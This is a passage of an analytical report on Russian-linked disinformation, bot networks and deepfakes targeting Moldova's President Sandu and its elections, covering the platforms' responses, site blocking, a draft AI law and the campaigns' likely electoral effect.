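On 29 September Shor launched a Telegram chatbot called "STOP UE" ("Stop EU") to recruit paid campaigners against the referendum. To join, people had to provide a phone number, their location, a photograph of an identity document and a facial scan. The bot promised 500 lei ($28) for registering and 150 lei for each Facebook post, up to ten posts a month. Recruits would get 5,000 lei if a majority at their polling station voted against the EU and for Shor's candidate. The money was to go through accounts at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under sanctions. Moldovan police reported that 130,000 people had received more than $15 million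 in transfers from Russia in September alone.

Shor announced the chatbot on his own channel, so attribution is straightforward. He claimed more than 800,000 supporters, but the bot's own data showed about 20,000 users. Anonymous Facebook pages advertised it with a short video of young people in motion. DFRLab found ten pages promoting the bot, Shor's videos or his Victory bloc, all posing as neutral news sources like the 36 pages Olari had described in July.

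DFRLab was more cautious about linking Shor's campaign to a series of forged letters that state institutions and other employers received in September and October. One, supposedly from the labour ministry, told employers that migrants had to make up at least 30 percent of their staff. Another claimed that Moldovan men aged 18 to 45 would have to join an EU military corps and go to Ukraine. The letters served the same aims as the campaign, but DFRLab knew of no public evidence connecting the two.

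A third operation, "Nu Acum" ("Not Now"), recruited volunteers against EU membership through a website and bought advertisements on YouTube and pro-Russian websites. DFRLab does not identify its organisers. Meta, which can see account data that outside researchers cannot, traced a separate network of about a dozen fake Russian-language news brands to individuals in Russia and Transnistria.

### Later networks

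Olari published two more investigations in March 2025. DFRLab's *Telegram network seeks to manipulate Moldova’s local political discourse* covers 39 automated Telegram channels that posed as local news sources for different parts of Moldova and promoted Shor. Olari judged that the network was probably Russian because an analytics service listed the channels' location as Russia, their Romanian contained errors typical of machine translation from Russian, and a website they promoted was registered in Moscow.

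DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign sows anti-Europe division in Moldova* (2025) describes 4,484 accounts that left 15,284 comments on Facebook and Telegram between October 2024 and March 2025. Every comment linked to one Telegram channel, "Forbidden Channel". The comments attacked Sandu and praised Shor, but the report does not identify who ran the accounts.

Undercover reporting produced much firmer evidence later that year. Journalists from the BBC and the Moldovan newspaper *Ziarul de Gardă* posed as activists and joined secret Telegram groups, where Russian-speaking "curators" set daily quotas for posts and comments. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) built on their work and identified 253 fake accounts, mostly on TikTok. The accounts had 28,708 posts with about 55 million views, and nearly one post in five mentioned Sandu.

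The operation first promoted Shor's Victory bloc. When the authorities refused to register several parties linked to Shor, the curators told at least some activists to switch to another party, Moldova Mare, and delete all traces of Victory from their accounts. The journalists had seen the instructions themselves, so they did not have to infer central control from matching hashtags or posting times. DFRLab does not mention deepfakes of Sandu among the operation's posts.

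Gagauznews, one of the channels that shared the celebrity video, partly rebranded as Media Pulse Moldova in 2025. Moldova's security service had closed the Gagauznews website in 2022. DFRLab's *Gagauznews rebrands to launder sanctioned content into Moldova* identifies a TikTok post comparing private account statistics from both brands as one of the strongest clues linking them. A media ownership database lists a public association headed by Victor Petrov, a Gagauz politician under EU sanctions, as the manager of Gagauznews. Petrov denies any involvement with the association.

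Moldova's Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation accuses Gagauznews of constantly producing and distributing deepfakes. DFRLab quotes this accusation, but its own examples of Gagauznews content are mostly clips from banned Russian media and posts supporting politicians close to Shor.

DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) shows several accounts posting invented protest scenes with calls to demonstrate on 25 March 2026. These scenes did not imitate any particular person, but they could make a movement look larger than it was.

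### Matryoshka's bots

The Russian-language music video of 2025 spread through Matryoshka's accounts on X. According to The Insider, the network usually spreads a video in one of two ways. In one, a bot posts the clip and another links to it under posts by major news outlets. In the other, one account uploads the clip and dozens more repost it, so that it seems to be going viral.

Maitland and colleagues counted 39 false claims about Moldova from Matryoshka, beginning in mid-April 2025, the month parliament set the date of the September election. They found none from the previous year. The fakes imitated 23 media outlets and gained nearly 2 million views on Telegram.

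One of the most successful videos, which appeared on Telegram in late May with a fake BBC logo, claimed that dead people had cast 42 percent of absentee ballots in the 2024 presidential election. By early June, the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that repeat pro-Kremlin claims, had published articles about it. In mid-June, fifty anonymous TikTok accounts spread the claim in one day. When NewsGuard asked ChatGPT about the claim in July, it repeated the claim and cited one of the Pravda articles.

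Matryoshka also made deepfakes of people around Sandu. From 8 July 2025 it released videos of the government spokesman, Daniel Vodă, that combined real press footage with AI-generated sound. *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025), a report by the American intelligence company Recorded Future, explains that the fake Vodă appeared to rebut accusations that Matryoshka had invented. A government denial would make an obscure accusation seem serious enough to need an answer.

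The operation also emails its fakes to journalists and fact-checkers. Recorded Future judged that the operation probably reached more of its target audience through articles debunking the stories than through its original posts.

Several organisations link Matryoshka to Russia, using partly different evidence. The cybersecurity company Silent Push found technical traces connecting the Moldovan campaign to Absatz, a Russian news site. For the music video, AFP and The Insider relied only on Antibot4Navalny for the link. Its attribution is reasonable evidence that a Russian bot network distributed the video, but it does not identify who wrote the song or generated the images.

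### A former Sputnik Moldova editor

The evidence about the former Sputnik Moldova editor-in-chief comes from an unusual source: Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the AI the editor used. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published the Russian articles that the editor had produced with Claude. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated them, which made a single story look as if several newsrooms had confirmed it.

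Anthropic could compare text from its own system with what later appeared in public, and it is highly confident that the material went to Russian state media. The measured reach was modest, with about 2,000 views for one matching Telegram post. Anthropic found no other exact copies of that post, although RIA Novosti used similar headlines. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

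## How the state and the platforms responded, and what effect the videos had

On the day the New Year video appeared, Sandu's office said it was fake. In the passages that Radio Moldova and Balkan Insight quote, the office says the makers falsified the image and sound to weaken democratic institutions. It offers no technical evidence there, such as the footage behind the face swap or a comparison of the voices.

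The denial was probably enough to show that this video was fake, since Sandu knows whether she recorded a greeting and a president would be very unlikely to read such a script. The claim about the makers' aims is weaker because the office did not say who they were. The office also advised citizens to rely on official and reliable sources, but that is hard to do when the fake comes from a channel called "Official Sandu", unless viewers already know which accounts are hers.

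In a post that Rusica quotes, Sandu warned that the lies would increase and asked people to analyse what they read. The post adds no evidence about the video either.

### The prank call of October 2022

Fourteen months earlier, the same office had called another video "an image and sound trick" and an attempt at "deepfake manipulation", according to IPN's *Presidential administration denies authenticity of alleged discussion of President Sandu*. That video's origin remains in dispute. Two Russian pranksters released it, and according to Balkan Insight, they had talked to Sandu on a call while posing as Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal. In the video, she appears to say that Moldova is ready to announce a mobilisation and that she is discussing it with Romania.

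The pranksters may have published a real call with Sandu unaltered, edited one, or made the whole recording with AI. If the office's denial is true, the recording is not faithful, but Sandu may still have taken the call. The dispute seems unresolved, since neither Balkan Insight nor IPN mentions a full recording, a call log or a forensic analysis.

The circumstantial evidence favours a real call. The description of the pranksters fits Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, a Russian duo known as Vovan and Lexus. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022), a study of hoax calls to political leaders, reports that they had already posed as Shmyhal in March 2022 to reach Britain's defence and home secretaries. The call to the defence secretary began with an email from a supposed aide at the Ukrainian embassy, which one government department forwarded to the Ministry of Defence, a method that needs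 no AI. But Walker warns that pranksters can edit a recording to change what a leader said, so Sandu's office could be right about the words even if the call took place.

Other governments have handled such calls differently. In November 2022 the Polish president's office admitted that Andrzej Duda had spoken to a man posing as Emmanuel Macron, according to Reuters' *Russian prankster impersonating Macron spoke to Poland's Duda after blast* (2022). The admission was embarrassing, but it confirmed that the call had happened. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin and Budapest, who had each talked to someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv, blamed deepfake technology, though Fortune (2022) reported that some experts doubted this.

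A politician fooled by an impostor has a reason to blame a deepfake, because being fooled by advanced technology sounds less careless. Politicians can also discredit a genuine recording by calling it a deepfake. Most listeners cannot check the claim, and each real deepfake makes the next such claim more plausible. Legal scholars call this advantage the "liar's dividend". An official denial is therefore weak evidence on its own, particularly when the politician might really have said the words in the recording. This does not show that Sandu's office lied about the 2022 call.

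### What the platforms removed

Moldovan officials asked the platforms for help well before the first known deepfakes of Sandu appeared. In March 2023 Prime Minister Recean and six other European heads of government signed an open letter asking technology companies to act against disinformation. The authorities also repeatedly asked Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Telegram to deal with paid posts linked to Shor, according to Balkan Insight.

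In November 2023 Sandu's office asked Meta to remove the false resignation video. Radio Moldova does not report whether Meta did so or how long the advertisement ran. The fakes appeared two days before the local elections, so even if Meta removed the video within the week, it could have been too late to protect voters.

Most of the later actions concerned money or hidden identities:

| Date | Action | Main issue |
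|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Sandu's office asks Meta to remove the resignation video | Deepfake |
| June 2024 | Meta blocks the pages of Shor and three affiliates | Meta's rules on dangerous organisations and individuals |
| September–October 2024 | Meta blocks ten pages that DFRLab examined and 22 similar ones | Pages posing as neutral news sources |
| 10 October 2024 | Telegram blocks 15 channels and 95 chatbots linked to Shor's Victory bloc | Illegal party funding and vote-buying |
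| 11 October 2024 | Meta announces the removal of a network of fake news brands | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour |

These measures could still have reduced the spread of deepfakes, because pages that Meta has blocked can no longer advertise them. But they are not evidence that the platforms had found a way to detect or remove fake videos of Sandu.

The blocks also came late and were incomplete. Meta acted against Shor's own pages about twenty months after American sanctions had made it illegal for the company to do business with him. DFRLab found in the Meta Ad Library that the 22 similar pages had spent 36,500 euros on advertisements between 8 September and 7 October 2024. Telegram did not block Shor's main chatbot, "STOP UE". Users of the blocked chatbots received invitations to join it, and its membership grew from 16,000 to more than 20,000 in the last days before the vote.

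In September 2024 TikTok, Google, Meta and Microsoft agreed to work directly with fact-checkers and civil society groups to speed up their responses, according to DFRLab's *Why Moldova is a make-or-break moment to combat Russian interference* (2024). Telegram, where the New Year video first appeared, was not among them.

Paid advertising on Facebook remained a problem a year later. The Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation, the state body set up in 2023 to coordinate Moldova's response, counted more than 150 reports of fake accounts and content on Facebook within a few hours on election day in September 2025. Just 26 paid advertisements had gained at least 1.3 million "interactions". The Centre does not define the term, which probably includes views, and does not say whether any of the advertisements contained deepfakes.

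### A fake of the electoral commission's president

In 2025 the state answered one deepfake with much better evidence than it had offered in December 2023. On 27 May the Telegram channel Gagauznews published a video in which Angelica Caraman, the president of the Central Electoral Commission, seemed to say that French funding of a Moldovan party would not count as foreign interference. At the end of July foreign websites revived the story, and about 1,600 accounts on X reposted it at an average interval of 45 seconds. Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry, also promoted it.

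The commission said that Caraman had never made the statement and that the video was AI-generated. It notified other state institutions, which began looking for who made it. The commission also warned that knowingly spreading false information about an election is a crime, the state news agency Moldpres reported in *Moldovan Central Electoral Commission's reaction to distribution of falsified video*.

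The Centre later printed Caraman's real words beside the false ones, which let readers check the denial. In the original, she was answering a question about why candidates no longer needed an integrity certificate, and France did not come up. But the Centre's report came out on 3 October, five days after the election and more than four months after the fake first appeared.

In an interview quoted in Radio Moldova's *AI deepfakes target Moldova elections amid Russian influence*, Sandu said that many well-informed people, including some whose job was to fight fakes, had believed a fake video of an official. She did not name Caraman, but Radio Moldova connects her remark with the video of him. Her account is second-hand, and she had a political interest in stressing the danger, but it is one of the few public statements about whether anyone in Moldova believed a political deepfake.

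### Blocked websites and free speech

The authorities have relied heavily on blocking websites. They blocked over 100 sites between Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and September 2025, including 35 in the 2025 election year, according to EDMO's *Republic of Moldava two days before the elections* (2025). Many soon returned under new addresses. For example, the Russian propaganda project salutmld.su reappeared at salutmld.online. The website of the "Nu Acum" campaign against EU membership lost its Moldovan audience when it was blocked in 2024, but the campaign continued on Telegram and pro-Russian sites.

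Opponents of the government call these measures censorship. EDMO treats much of this criticism as part of a disinformation campaign, because it often comes with false claims that Moldova is a dictatorship. But some objections do not depend on those claims. The intelligence service asked providers to block parlamentleak.com, a site that published emails leaked from parliament. The Centre confirms that parliament's email server was compromised, so some of the emails may have been genuine. Blocking genuine emails, even stolen ones, goes beyond restricting fabricated news, and voters may have a legitimate interest in what their representatives wrote.

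LibMod's *The Russian FIMI Playbook in Moldova*, which is critical of Russia, also raises a practical objection. It argues that good governance, democratic oversight and a resilient society work better than censorship alone, because influence operations exploit existing weaknesses. The quick return of the blocked sites supports that view.

The authorities reply that they target foreign disinformation and threats to people's safety. In the summer of 2025 a rumour spread that the government would suspend Telegram and TikTok two weeks before the election. The government spokesman, Daniel Vodă, called it speculation, and Sandu said she did not want "extreme measures" such as suspending Telegram and was trying other solutions. The Centre wants stronger legal means to punish those behind disinformation, but says these must not undermine press freedom. The authorities' reply would be more convincing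 if they explained who reviews a decision to block a site and how its owners can appeal.

### Rules on deepfakes

At the end of 2023, Balkan Insight reported that Moldova had no law or national strategy on AI. (The article's wording was "the use of OpenAI", which apparently meant AI in general.) Three years later, the government had drafted an AI law, but none was in force.

The Ministry of Economic Development and Digitalisation opened a public consultation on its draft law on the use of artificial intelligence in November 2026, with a deadline of 8 December. Moldpres' *MDED propune cadrul legal privind utilizarea inteligenței artificiale* explains that the law would adopt parts of the EU's AI Act and take effect on 1 January 2028. It would then ban intimate deepfakes and some other harmful uses of AI. The duty to label deepfakes would apply only from 2029, after the next presidential election,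 due in 2028. Fines would reach 2 million lei or 1 percent of a company's global turnover. *UE introduce noi reguli pentru conținutul generat de inteligența artificială* (Genunchi, 2026) reports that the EU introduced rules on labelling deepfakes in August 2026.

Michelle Iliev, the state secretary responsible for digitalisation, defended the draft by arguing that the state cannot punish what no written rule covers. Iliev and the electoral commission, which warned that spreading election lies is already a crime, can both be right. Existing law may punish a lie about an election whatever tool produced it, while no AI law yet deals with deepfakes as such. In Moldpres' *Republica Moldova pregătește o lege pentru protejarea cetățenilor de deepfake-uri*, Iliev also describes harms beyond politics, including identity theft and cyberattacks.

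A rule requiring deepfakes to be labelled would probably have done little against the known fakes of Sandu, because people who post through pages with invented names are unlikely to label their work or pay a fine. The ban on intimate deepfakes would not cover these fakes either. The labelling rule could help indirectly if it made companies that offer AI tools build marks into their output that platforms could detect.

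Moldova's laws were perhaps not its main weakness. In a study for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, Boțan and colleagues described the country's legal framework as relatively solid in areas such as elections and broadcasting, but also found persistent vulnerabilities that Russia exploits.

### What the election results can show

The candidates and causes the fakes supported mostly lost. In November 2023 the candidate whom the fake Sandu had endorsed for mayor of Chișinău lost to the incumbent, Ion Ceban, who won in the first round. On 20 October 2024 the EU referendum passed with about 50.4 percent of the vote. Sandu won 42 percent in the first round of the presidential election the same day and beat Alexandr Stoianoglo, a former prosecutor general, in the November runoff with about 55 percent. In September 2025 PAS won about 50 percent of the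 vote and 55 of the 101 seats in parliament.

The videos did not stop Sandu or her party from winning. Nobody knows what the results would have been without them, so it is unclear whether they lost her votes. They could even have helped her by angering her supporters.

Only about 10,500 votes separated the two sides in the referendum, making it the one vote in which a very small effect could have changed the outcome. But no well-documented deepfake of Sandu dates from the last months of that campaign, and vote-buying would explain any distortion much better. According to the Kyiv Independent, officials had evidence that around 130,000 people were to take bribes, and police said that Shor had transferred $39 million to buy votes in September and October. Shor denies wrongdoing. The newspaper equates 130,000 people with about 20 percent of the 1.5 million ballots, but the correct figure is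 just under 9 percent, which is still roughly twelve times the margin.

The 2025 election result is also hard to interpret. Two days before the vote, the electoral commission excluded the Heart of Moldova party over suspected illegal financing, which removed the party's 25 candidates from the main pro-Russian bloc. A change in the bloc's support could reflect that exclusion, the many other influence operations or ordinary politics rather than the videos.

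The Centre concluded that the immediate electoral impact of Russian interference in 2025 was "limited". It inferred this mainly from the election result, and it was partly judging its own work. It also warned of lasting damage to trust in institutions, but gave no measurements of trust before and after the campaign.

### Who saw the videos, and who believed them

Audience figures vary widely between the fakes. The Friendly Moldova advertisement reportedly reached a million users in 2023, though that figure is probably too high. In September 2025, bots on Telegram promoted an AI-generated YouTube video attacking Sandu. The video had only 2,900 views by 30 September. Odessa Journal's *How Kremlin bots attacked Moldova on election day* reports that 584 accounts posted 3,797 comments on election day alone. That is more comments than the video had views, though some of them urged votes for pro-Russian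 parties instead of promoting the video.

The most likely reason for the gap is that the advertiser paid Facebook to put the ad in people's feeds, whereas a bot's comment works only if someone clicks the link.

High view counts on X may not reflect reach within Moldova. Days before the 2025 election, Maitland, Lee and Roache (2025) found in *New Kremlin-Linked Influence Campaign Targeting Moldovan Elections Draws 17 Million Views* that false corruption claims from the Russian operation Storm-1516 had far outperformed Matryoshka's, which drew modest engagement. Seventeen million views is about seven times Moldova's population, so many probably came from abroad. Foreign viewers may have been an intended audience. According to Moldpres' *CCSCD report*, the Centre believes that Storm-1516 also uses deepfakes and scripted videos to turn people in EU countries against Moldova. If so, Moldovan election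 results would reflect only part of the effect.

None of these numbers measures whether people believed the videos. The OECD's incident monitor labels the fake video of Prime Minister Recean from September 2025 as having harmed communities, but bases this on the video's content and circulation. DFRLab and the Centre count accounts, money, views and interactions. The Barometer of Public Opinion, a survey conducted from 12 to 22 September 2025, measured party support and trust in politicians, which could have changed for many reasons.

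A useful study would ask a representative sample of Moldovans whether they remembered a particular fake, and also ask about an invented one to see how many people claim to remember a video that never existed. To measure persuasion, researchers would also need to show the clip to a random half of the participants, tell them afterwards that it was fake, and compare their views of Sandu with those of the other half.
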